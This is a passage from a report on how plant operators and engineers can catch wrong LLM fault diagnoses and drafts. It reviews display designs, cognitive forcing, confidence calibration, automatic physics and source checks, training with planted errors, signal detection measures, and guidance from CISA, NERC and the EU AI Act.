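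Analysts edited 75 LLM drafts and reported correcting at least one factual error in 59% of them. The typical edit changed 27% of the text. Two other analysts preferred the edited drafts to the original human summaries in 77% of 150 comparisons.

That is a good result for LLM drafts with human editing, but the comparison favoured them somewhat. The original authors had written their summaries during normal work, perhaps in a hurry, and the edited drafts were longer. The two judges chose the better summary but did not count the remaining errors, so the study does not show how many mistakes the editors missed. Editing also did not save a statistically significant amount of time (it took 250 seconds on average, against 310 for writing from scratch).

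One analyst valued writing summaries as a chance to check that the investigation had answered all its original questions. A technician who has to write down why the bearing on P-201 wore out may realise that nobody knows, but may not notice this when approving a draft that already gives the cause as "normal wear".

Better models could make editing harder. In *VArsity* (2025), power-engineering students looked for errors in ChatGPT's solutions to circuit problems. In 2023, when many errors were obvious, 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them. A 2025 class did worse with a newer model whose mistake was subtler. Fixing errors was harder than finding them, as 18 of the 28 students in 2023 could not give a fully correct solution.

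### Correct drafts that leave something out

A draft can also do harm without containing a false statement. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that engineers who start from an AI's safety analysis consider fewer hazards than they would alone. The paper is theoretical and concerns hazard analysis, but the argument applies to maintenance reports too. An engineer who reviews the first P-201 report would confirm that the vibration matches bearing wear and might never think about the shafts.

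Siddique describes four effects of an AI draft and gives each an illustrative value. The draft narrows the kinds of hazard an engineer thinks of (0.8), and checking it leaves less time to look for anything else (0.3). Engineers doubt findings that the AI did not make (0.7), and managers cut the time for the analysis because the draft took only minutes (0.6).

Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. The engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed is then

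0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.086

Together, the engineer and the AI find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 68% of the hazards, fewer than the engineer would have found alone. If the engineer works first and the AI then suggests additions, Siddique's formula gives 90%.

The comparison is less fair than it looks, because Siddique cuts the engineer's time only when the AI goes first. With the same cut, the engineer-first result falls from 90% to about 67%, slightly below the AI-first result. With full time in both cases, the results are about 70% for AI first and 90% for engineer first. In this model, working first helps only if the engineer has enough time to do it properly, and a plant that buys report-writing software to save engineering hours may well cut that time.

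## Which displays make it easier to catch a wrong diagnosis?

A wrong diagnosis is easier to catch when the screen also shows the reading that contradicts it. In the pump example, the control system had the water temperature and motor current, but the message mentioned neither. Designers can also list rival causes, make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, or test the text automatically before anyone reads it. Most of the evidence for these choices comes from online workers. Operators have tried a few of the designs, but no experiment described here tested whether a display helped operators reject a wrong LLM diagnosis.

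### Live readings beside the text

A display can link each claim in a diagnosis to its data, so that selecting "fallen 18% in the past 40 minutes" opens the flow trend next to the text. This exposes an invented or outdated number, but not a drifting meter, because the trend also shows the 18% fall. The display also has to name a reading that would refute the diagnosis and show that reading's current value.

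People are more likely to look at evidence on the same screen than to follow a link to it. Warren and colleagues report that only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources, whereas 64% of their participants opened both evidence documents for every claim. In early pilot sessions without a time limit, people often focused so much on the evidence that they ignored the AI, and the researchers had to change the task. An operator who reads the plant data and ignores the AI's text is hard to mislead with a wrong diagnosis.

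Reading evidence takes time, and Warren and colleagues' participants needed about half an hour for eight claims and a questionnaire. Two trend lines are much quicker to read than two documents. They can also stay in view, an advantage the dashboard had over the chat in Figliè and colleagues' experiment.

Some of the AutoCAMS students opened the right reading but missed what it meant. A display could show the actual value next to the expected one, such as "30°C now, about 32°C if the pump were failing", so that the operator only has to compare two numbers. This idea is based on the students' mistakes, and no experiment has tested it on operators. Kim's LLMs, at least, were harder to mislead about bearings when the evidence matched the possible faults.

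For each fault, engineers should choose in advance the readings that would refute that diagnosis and store them in a table. An LLM that has already diagnosed a pump fault may select a reading, such as the flow, that also fits the other possible cause.

### Rival causes instead of one verdict

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed "evaluative AI", in which the person picks a possible cause and the machine supplies the evidence for and against it, without having to recommend anything.

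Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version based on the weight of evidence. For two rival causes, the weight of a reading is:

weight for cause A over cause B = log [P(reading if A is true) ÷ P(reading if B is true)]

A positive weight favours A, a negative weight favours B, and a weight of zero favours neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the flow reading falls steadily with 90% of damaged pumps and 90% of drifting meters. The weight is log₁₀ (0.9 ÷ 0.9) = 0, so the falling reading, which is the only evidence in the original pump message, cannot separate the two causes. Suppose also that the water temperature is normal with 5% of pumps damaged badly enough to cut the flow by 18%, and with 95% of drifting meters. The weight of a normal temperature for pump damage is log₁₀ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ −1.3, which is strong evidence that the meter is drifting.

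In Le and colleagues' experiments, people who saw evidence for and against each possibility decided more accurately than people who received a recommendation. They relied less on the machine, and were slightly more likely to rely on it too little. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), however, reports that showing evidence for and against did not improve decisions, and that it slowed people down without changing their reported workload. Many participants looked at the evidence only superficially. A short list of readings that distinguish the possible causes would give operators less to skim than a full list of arguments.

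Some grid operators already use TenneT's GridOptions, which shows evidence for and against each plan it offers. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested it in the control room with all eight of its users, who are senior operators (*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, 2025). All eight completed the 11 set steps, four without help. Three operators then used the tool freely, rated its usability at 91.7 out of 100 and reported almost no workload.

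The researchers picked two of those three because they did so well on the set steps. More importantly, the test included no poor suggestions from the AI, so it doesn't show whether operators would notice one. GridOptions also plans up to 24 hours ahead, so operators have far more time to compare options than they would after an alarm.

A list of causes ranked only by probability can make a dangerous but unlikely one easy to miss. In *Development of the Delphi Display Concept for Alternative Explanations Decision-Making Support*, Weaver, Gwynne and St. John (2018) designed a display for deepwater drilling that matches each combination of indicators with all its plausible explanations, including high-risk ones that a crew might overlook. They call their preliminary evaluations promising.

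*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display that links possible diagnoses to live values and trends, shows whether the plant meets the conditions for using an abnormal operating procedure, and estimates the time left before the reactor trips (shuts down automatically). But the top diagnosis appears alone in a yellow panel, and the alternatives appear only when the operator selects it, so an operator in a hurry would see only one diagnosis. The display also shows sensor checks only when the software has found a fault, so a sensor with undetected drift looks the same as a healthy one. Cho and Lee have not yet tested the display with operators but plan to.

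### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photos of meals, chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates, and then picked a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people either decide before seeing the suggestion, with the option to revise their answer afterward, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. The table covers the choice of ingredient to replace.

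| | Right choice, all meals | Right choice when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion with a forcing step | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better. Overall accuracy barely changed because, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, forcing also makes people rely less on correct advice. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it.

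The value of forcing therefore depends on how often the machine is wrong. In this experiment, the advice was wrong for a quarter of the meals, and the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and people behaved the same way, forcing would add about 1 percentage point to overall accuracy (0.05 × 19) and subtract almost 5 (0.95 × 5). A plant's managers might still accept that net loss if the errors caught by forcing were the dangerous ones.

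Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than those without forcing (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average ratings of trust, preference and difficulty did not differ significantly, so their dislike of forcing seems to have been mild. Even so, people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a plant that chooses a display by asking operators which one they prefer could easily choose the one that misleads them most.

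Later tests are less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. None of the three groups accepted flawed work significantly less often than people given no exercise. Looking for assumptions worked better than asking "what if", though people found the "what if" questions more helpful. But in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group judged the AI's work less accurately than the group given no exercise. The exercises did not measurably increase workload.

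*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing worsened automation bias, and also mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

Forcing operators to wait or to enter a suspected cause is poorly suited to an alarm flood. A flood leaves less than a minute for each alarm, so a 30-second wait would use up more than half of that time. Operators who had to enter a cause for every alarm might also learn to tap the first one on the list. None of these tests involved plant operators.

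### Stated uncertainty and refusing to diagnose

A confidence figure is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the diagnoses marked "90% confident" are right. LLMs do not reliably meet this standard. Malyi and colleagues rejected 12% of the wind-farm failure modes that GPT-5.4 had reported with high confidence.

Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, suggest asking an LLM the same question several times in different words. They asked an assistant based on GPT-4o, now an old model, for the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy common in nuclear plants. It gave 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. These answers are close, but all of them left out that stiffness depends on temperature and drops to 125.5 gigapascals at about 1,090°C. This method gives a useful warning when the answers differ, but their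 agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

Software that measures agreement by counting shared words can also overstate it. Such software would rate "the pump is failing" and "the pump is not failing" as nearly identical. Lybeck and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a similar pair of sentences.

Showing a confidence figure may make little difference by itself. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

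The system can also use the figure to decide whether to name a cause at all. If p is the chance that the diagnosis is right, showing it pays when

p × benefit of a right diagnosis > (1 − p) × harm of a wrong one

Suppose a right diagnosis saves 5 minutes and a wrong one wastes 45. The system should name a cause only if the probability that it is right is above 45 ÷ (5 + 45) = 90%. If the LLM reports 95% confidence but is right only 75% of the time, the plant loses an average of 0.25 × 45 − 0.75 × 5 = 7.5 minutes per diagnosis. To check for such overconfidence, each plant would have to compare reported confidence with what technicians later find, which is difficult for dangerous faults because they are rare.

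When an LLM declines to diagnose a fault, the operator has more work to do, but Wickens and colleagues found that a missing diagnosis did less harm than a wrong one. The LLM can still help by listing the remaining possible causes and the reading that would distinguish between them. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for judging industrial LLM advice in which "verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as valid answers. It classes an incomplete diagnosis as "safe containment" if it comes with a suitable instruction to wait or check. A benchmark that rewards only correct fault names would encourage the LLM to guess.

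### The specialist model's own result

When an LLM explains a specialist model's result, the operator may never see the original label. LLMs sometimes override a correct label, as they often did in Kim's test. If the display shows the label beside the LLM's text, the operator can see when the two disagree and knows to check.

Agreement between the specialist and the LLM is weaker evidence than it seems. A specialist with no signature for meter drift cannot identify the meter as the fault, and an LLM that repeats the specialist's label adds no new evidence. The display should therefore list the likely faults that the specialist cannot recognise.

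*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three full-scope simulator experiments in which licensed nuclear crews used displays that showed what automation was doing, although the automation did not diagnose faults. In two of them, the screens showed the activity of controllers, protections and other automation for individual parts of the plant, and the crews benefited. In the third, a program carried out whole procedures and had its own display, and the experiment did not find the same benefit. A specialist's label beside the pump on the normal process screen resembles the displays that helped, while an assistant in a separate window is closer to the one that did not.

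Revealing more about automation does not reliably help operators, although hiding it can be dangerous. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed experiments on a military framework for showing how automation reasons, and found inconsistent effects on performance and weak or partial effects on workload. They also discussed the Boeing 737 MAX 8 accidents, which involved an automatic flight-control function that designers had deliberately made invisible to pilots.

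Showing the specialist's result could also add to an alarm flood if the specialist often raises false alarms, as Kim's did. A display could avoid this by showing the label only after an ordinary alarm has sounded.

### Automatic checks before the text appears

Software can test a diagnosis before the operator sees it, which takes none of the operator's time. For the pump, a heat balance is enough:

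heat removed = water flow × specific heat of water × temperature rise

If the reactor gives off the same amount of heat and the flow falls to 82% of normal, the water's temperature rise grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22. Water that normally enters at 20°C and leaves at 30°C would then leave at 32.2°C. If it still leaves at 30°C, the flow reading of 82% conflicts with the temperature readings, and the software can hold back the advice to switch pumps. The test also assumes that the temperature sensors work.

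A simulation can test the recommended action as well, since a correct diagnosis may still lead to a harmful response. *ADMITBench* includes five tests that a piece of advice must pass:

- The record is complete and consistent.
- Valid evidence supports the advice.
- The advice reflects the hazard correctly.
- The system has the authority to propose the action, and procedures allow it.
- The simulated consequences are acceptable.

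Misra and colleagues built a framework to evaluate systems before use, with profiles for a reactor and a distillation column. Advice that fails any one of its criteria is ineligible, however well it does on the others. The system under test also cannot shorten the simulated period to leave out delayed harm. The framework is a proposal, and the researchers did not study operators.

Idaho National Laboratory has developed a check on the text itself for VIPER, its maintenance tool. Reeves, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reliability of Large Language Models for Nuclear Power Plant Diagnostics*, describe how it works:

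1. A search finds relevant passages in manuals, papers and work orders, and an LLM writes an answer from them.
2. The LLM splits the answer and the passages into "atomic facts", the smallest claims that each sentence contains.
3. A language model trained to compare statements judges whether each fact in the answer follows from a fact in the passages, contradicts it, or neither.
4. A fact passes if a source fact supports it with a probability of at least 50%.

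In one example, an answer described a plant's circulating water system as a heat sink for the main steam turbine and other equipment. The source mentioned the turbine but not the other equipment, so two of the answer's three facts passed, and the sentence scored 67%. The unsupported fact may well be true, because the method checks only whether the source supports each fact. The method agreed with a human checker 87% of the time, but the test covered only five answers.

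The original pump message would probably pass this check. It contains three main claims about the fault: the flow reading is low, it has fallen 18% in 40 minutes, and a steady decline is consistent with pump damage. The sensor record supports the first two and a pump manual would support the third, so the message could score 100% even if it named the wrong cause.

### Why a second opinion may not be independent

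A second LLM that receives the same false flow reading will probably also diagnose a pump fault. The manual is correct that a damaged pump can cause a steady decline in flow, but operators can't use it to check whether this decline is real. Both seem to confirm the diagnosis, but it still depends on one meter.

Suppose two LLMs each misdiagnose 10% of faults. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. But suppose half of each LLM's errors come from bad sensor readings that mislead both. Those readings alone make both wrong in 5% of cases. In the remaining 95%, each is independently wrong about 5.3% of the time, which adds 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.3%. Both are therefore wrong in about 5.3% of cases, more than five times the 1% the plant would expect if the errors were independent.

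An independent check needs a measurement that the suspected fault cannot affect. The water temperature and motor current qualify, provided they don't share a faulty signal converter with the flow meter. A reading from a portable flow meter would be better still, if there is time to send a technician.

### The pump message, rewritten

The original message gave one cause and one instruction. This invented version keeps the LLM's wrong diagnosis because a good display has to work even when the LLM is wrong.

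A display could make a wrong diagnosis easier to catch by showing current readings beside those expected under each possible cause. Suppose cooling-water flow to reactor R-2 is low and the cause is uncertain. An LLM and a specialist model both suggest damage to pump P-201, but the specialist model cannot recognise meter drift. The flow reading, 82% and falling, fits either cause. The outlet water is steady at 30°C and the motor current at 41 A, which fits meter drift; with pump damage, they would be about 32°C and 37 A. The display would show this comparison and let the operator select each reading to see its trend. It would recommend leaving P-201 running and requesting a meter check if water and current are steady, and treating the low flow as real if the water passes 31°C. It would also state that the operator may start P-202 or shut down R-2 at any time.

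The display has about 110 words and numbers, so reading it should take about half a minute and leave time to glance at two trends. To check this estimate, a plant would have to time its own operators during simulated faults.

Each change deals with a particular weakness in the original:

- The heading gives the symptom and admits that the cause is uncertain, so the operator doesn't start from a confident verdict.
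- The table adds the two readings that contradict the LLM, with their expected values, so the operator doesn't need to remember how a damaged pump behaves.
- Meter drift comes from the engineers' fault table, so the LLM cannot leave it out.
- The specialist's line shows why its agreement with the LLM is no evidence against a faulty meter.
- The advice leaves a healthy pump alone and gives a temperature at which the operator should change course.
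- The last sentence makes clear that the operator can act without first proving the LLM wrong.

The table shows whether the flow has really fallen, which the operator needs to know before switching pumps. It does not distinguish pump damage from a half-closed valve or a clogged filter, because these would also make the water warmer and lower the motor current.

Letting operators adjust such a display themselves could make them more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on reducing bias from AI advice, cites an earlier experiment in which people who believed they had customised a recommendation system were more likely to follow its advice, whether or not it was accurate.

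### Urgent alarms and maintenance reports

An operator with an urgent alarm needs a few readings and a safe next step, while an engineer with a maintenance report has time for a fuller investigation.

| Design choice | Urgent alarm | Maintenance report |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Two or three live values beside their expected values | Full trends, past work orders and inspection results |
| Rival causes | The likeliest ones, a sensor fault and any dangerous one | Every plausible cause, with a test for each |
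| Forcing | None during a flood | The engineer records a cause before opening the draft |
| Uncertainty | "Cause uncertain" and the next check | Confidence with its track record |
| Specialist's result | One line, including what it cannot recognise | Full output and the data it used |
| Automatic checks | A physics test that finishes within seconds | Physics, simulation and a check of every fact against its source |

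Forcing makes more sense for the maintenance report because a few extra minutes rarely matter there. With the repeatedly failing bearing, an engineer who had to write down a cause before reading the draft might have thought of the shafts. The engineer would have to work from the vibration data rather than the old work orders, which already listed "normal wear".

The report could also list its assumptions separately so that staff can correct them. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people were better at verifying an AI's data analysis when they could edit its intermediate goals and assumptions. For P-201, one line would read "Assumes correct shaft alignment; no measurement on record". A technician could then check the alignment before fitting the next bearing.

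## What do training, working practice and official rules add?

Training can make people check a machine's diagnoses more carefully, but mainly for the kind of failure they saw in training. Each plant therefore has to measure whether its own operators catch wrong diagnoses, which most official texts on AI in industry don't call for. The training experiments were laboratory simulations with people who had learned the process within hours or days, and the diagnostic aids were not LLMs.

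### Practice with wrong diagnoses

The Berlin laboratory behind the AutoCAMS experiments first tried this kind of training with 24 people. The researchers warned everyone that the diagnostic aid could fail, and showed some participants a few wrong diagnoses during training. In the later test, those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid more thoroughly than those who had only been warned.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, point out that the training changed what people did after the aid named a fault, but not what they did while it reported nothing. An operator trained this way would check a message about a failing pump, but would be no more likely than before to notice a failing pump that the aid had missed.

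More checking doesn't guarantee better decisions. Some AutoCAMS students opened every necessary reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis. There is some evidence that experience helps with decisions too. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that seeing the aid fail affected automation bias, trust and checking more than seeing it succeed did.

### Practice with missed faults

Bahner and colleagues then tested training in which the aid missed faults. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. Everyone learned to find faults by hand in a four-hour session, then practised with the aid on ten faults. For one group, the aid failed to report two of the ten, and the experimenter gave feedback every 20 minutes so that nobody could overlook the failures. For the other group, the aid reported and diagnosed all ten correctly. Both groups had heard that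 the aid might fail.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute just before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Necessary readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
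| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The last two rows give the combined average for both groups because the groups did not differ. Each group had only about ten people, so one person can change a group's percentage by roughly ten points.

Training in which the aid missed faults made students watch the process more closely and catch the first fault it failed to report afterwards. The other group learned to watch more closely after only one missed fault, but in a real plant that fault could cause an accident. Neither group became better at checking diagnoses. About three quarters of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, even though the aid had already missed two faults in the same session.

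Bahner and colleagues see something good in this, because people can evidently tell which function of a machine has failed and distrust only that function. Appropriate reliance requires such selective distrust when the other functions are reliable. But a function may seem reliable to trainees simply because they have never seen it fail.

### Both kinds of failure, a week later

A later experiment compared the two kinds of training directly. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an automatic repair system. During training, the system always worked for some people, sometimes misdiagnosed faults for others, and sometimes missed faults for the rest. A week later, everyone took a three-hour test in which the system failed in both ways.

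People who had trained with a system that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, automation bias led to many more errors when the system misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. People's trust in the system differed after training, but those differences disappeared during the test, so a trust questionnaire at the end would not have identified the group prone to follow a wrong diagnosis.

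People seem to learn to check for the kind of failure they have met. A course for operators who will read LLM diagnoses should therefore include each kind of error the LLM makes: a wrong cause with accurate symptoms, a wrong label from the specialist model, an invented reading, and a fault the system never reports. It should also include a case in which the specialist model and the LLM agree on a wrong diagnosis. Nobody in these experiments read LLM text, so practice with one kind of written error may still help with another, but a plant should not count on it.

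The effect may also fade. The AutoCAMS students regained their trust after about 20 correct diagnoses, although they kept checking carefully. An operator could see that many within days of a training course. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training did reduce the problem in the experiments, which fits that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". A safety case that relies on training alone would therefore be weak.

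### Planted errors in a simulator

A plant can test how well its operators check diagnoses by including wrong ones in simulator sessions. The trainer sets up a fault, supplies a wrong diagnosis, and records whether the operator rejects it, how long that takes and which cause the operator then names. Most of the diagnoses in the session must be correct, since operators who expect frequent errors will check more than they would on a normal shift. The simulator must also reproduce the readings that contradict the wrong diagnosis. For the drifting flow meter, the water temperature and motor current would have to stay normal while the flow reading falls.

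A handful of such tests proves very little. Suppose operators accept a share p of wrong diagnoses. If the tests are independent, the chance that they reject all of n planted errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An operator who accepts 9.5% of wrong diagnoses has about a 5% chance of rejecting all 30 planted errors. A perfect score therefore shows only that the operator's true acceptance rate is probably below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 planted errors, all of them rejected. If one diagnosis in 20 is wrong, even 30 planted errors require 600 simulated diagnoses. Few plants could ask that of one operator, so they would have to combine results across crews, and perhaps across plants that use the same system.

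In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) goes further with what he calls a "wild idea": an LLM could give operators good and bad advice in random order, so that they have to stay active. Bye works for the Halden project, a long-running international programme of nuclear control-room research in Norway. His idea is close to the training that worked in Berlin if it is used in a simulator, but it would be hard to defend in a working control room, because some operators would follow the bad advice and others would start rejecting good advice.

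### Hits and false alarms

Counting only the wrong diagnoses that operators reject has an obvious flaw, since an operator who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, deals with this by counting two things:

- A hit is a wrong diagnosis that the operator rejects.
- A false alarm is a correct diagnosis that the operator rejects.

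*Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025) proposes this theory as a way to compare how trustworthy an LLM is with how far people trust it in nuclear power. It is a proposal without results, but the calculation is standard:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the operator rejects right and wrong diagnoses equally often, and a higher d′ means the operator tells them apart better.

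The table shows invented results for an operator who sees 20 wrong and 80 correct diagnoses, before training and after one of two courses.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1.4 |
| After course A | 14 of 20 (70%) | 15 of 80 (19%) | 1.4 |
| After course B | 14 of 20 (70%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 2.2 |

Before training, d′ is −0.25 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.4. Both courses raise the hit rate to 70%, so they would score equally on a test containing only planted errors. But course A only made the operator more suspicious of every diagnosis, whereas course B improved the operator's judgement. If 50 of the plant's next 1,000 diagnoses were wrong, the operator would catch 35 of them after either course, but would also reject about 178 correct diagnoses after course A and about 48 after course B.

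These measures are easier to use in a busy session than Schemmer and colleagues' measures of reliance because operators don't have to write down a first answer. But these measures don't show whether an operator who rejected a diagnosis then found the right cause, so the trainer should record that separately.

### Logs of what operators open

Simulator sessions are occasional, while a control system can record every day which readings an operator opens before acting. The Berlin results suggest that such logs can give early warning of who might follow a wrong diagnosis. During the nine faults that the aid handled correctly, students who later followed the wrong diagnosis opened an average of 49% of the necessary readings, while students who later caught it opened 89%.

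A plant would need separate scores for the share of necessary readings an operator opens after a diagnosis appears and for how often the operator looks at the process when the system reports nothing. Bahner and colleagues found no link between the two, so an operator can do well on one and badly on the other.

Logs have limits even when the scores are good. About one in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed. Operators who know that managers are counting clicks may open readings without looking at them. A better display can also make the logs useless, because an operator who always sees the water temperature and motor current beside the diagnosis has nothing to click on. The plant would then have to pause a simulator session and ask the operator what the readings showed, or track the operator's eyes.

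### Keeping the skill to disagree

An operator must know how the plant behaves to reject a wrong diagnosis, and Bainbridge warned that this knowledge fades without use. Bye asks whether people can still intervene after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored will be able to intervene.

A plant can check whether operators are losing diagnostic skill by having them diagnose simulated faults without the assistant, say twice a year, and comparing their speed and accuracy with earlier results. The first test has to take place before the plant introduces the assistant, to provide a baseline. Regular practice without the assistant would also give operators some of the experience that it takes away.

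Testing current staff doesn't help if the plant stops training new ones. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Carter Price (2026) of RAND, a US research organisation, warns that training and career pipelines for essential work could collapse if employers assume that permanent automation is about to arrive. (He is not the Price who tested the defence assistant.) A control room could have an excellent assistant and require operators to check it, but ten years later have nobody who has learned the process well enough to do so.

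*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a December paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, calls for protective measures in critical infrastructure now, before changes become too expensive. The authors expect AI to displace human labour there gradually, which would leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. For diagnostic assistants, this is a good reason to measure operators' skill before a plant reduces its crews. However, the argument is about infrastructure in general and does not rest on tests of operators.

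### Time and authority to overrule the machine

Training operators to check diagnoses is of little use if they have no time to do it. Suppose an assistant writes 60 diagnoses in a 12-hour shift and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all takes three hours, a quarter of the shift. If managers have cut a post because the assistant saves work, the remaining operators may not have those three hours. Managers then have to choose which diagnoses operators should check, for example those that recommend changing a running system, and accept that the rest go unchecked.

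It also matters whether an automatic system waits for a person to approve each action ("management by consent") or goes ahead unless a person stops it ("management by exception"). Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022), at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and two universities, compared these arrangements in a simulated nuclear control room, where participants followed emergency procedures as part of a three-person crew. *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust* reports that management by exception made some responses faster but did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios it increased workload and time pressure, particularly on simpler tasks.

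The automation in these studies carried out procedures and did not write diagnoses, but the result still counts against the idea that operators will have more time to think if the machine acts by default. Participants' general attitude to automation, measured beforehand, also predicted how they used it. Watkins and colleagues suggest that training could target people who expect automation to be perfect.

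An operator's authority to overrule the machine depends on what happens after a disagreement. If managers investigate every case in which an operator wrongly overruled the machine, but not those in which an operator wrongly followed it, operators will soon learn that following it is safer for them. A fairer review would record every disagreement, what the technicians eventually found, and a sample of the diagnoses that nobody questioned. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treats automation bias as a product of users, technical design and organisations, of which training addresses only the first.

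### The 2025 guidance from security agencies

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Two other US agencies and partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom helped write it. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because it may be unreliable and can make up plausible but false answers.

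Whether this rules out a written diagnosis depends on what counts as making a decision. The operator formally decides, but one who switches pumps because of a message, without checking any other reading, has in effect let the LLM decide. The agencies do not distinguish advice from decisions. They list supporting operators' decisions as a possible use of AI, but they expect LLMs to work mainly on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the plant.

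The agencies advise companies to train staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. Such checks would expose the drifting flow meter. They also advise companies to log the AI's inputs and outputs, to learn how often it raises false alarms or misses faults, and to set a level of performance below which the plant returns to systems without AI.

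The agencies also suggest that operators ask for AI outputs that document how the system reached its decision, so that people can validate them. This recommendation is more doubtful, because in several experiments people who read an LLM's explanations accepted more of its wrong answers. The agencies themselves regard it as an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for operational technology.

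They also work through a fictional case in which a company considers AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The company would judge success by a 25% cut in downtime, a 15% cut in maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The stated risk is that maintenance staff replace equipment too early, but none of the three measures shows whether they can spot a false prediction.

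Throughout the document, the agencies ask for evidence about the AI but only training for the people who use it. They list catching AI errors as a benefit of keeping humans involved, but don't ask companies to test whether those humans catch them. The guidance is also voluntary.

### Grid operators

NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, published a white paper in 2024 on AI in real-time grid operations. The paper is advisory, and only NERC's mandatory standards could require grid companies to prove that their operators catch wrong advice from AI.

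NERC's recent work on standards concerns the effect of computing, including AI, on the grid, not the use of AI by the people who run it. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026), an article in the trade magazine POWER, reports that NERC submitted a proposal to federal regulators in November 2026 on computational loads, which are large electricity users such as data centres. (This Patel is a journalist, not one of the researchers behind the industrial benchmarks.)

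A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, studied AI in grid control from 2022 to 2024. It warns that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect operations. The warning describes the risk for professionals but does not require anyone to measure it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of what the Act names "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

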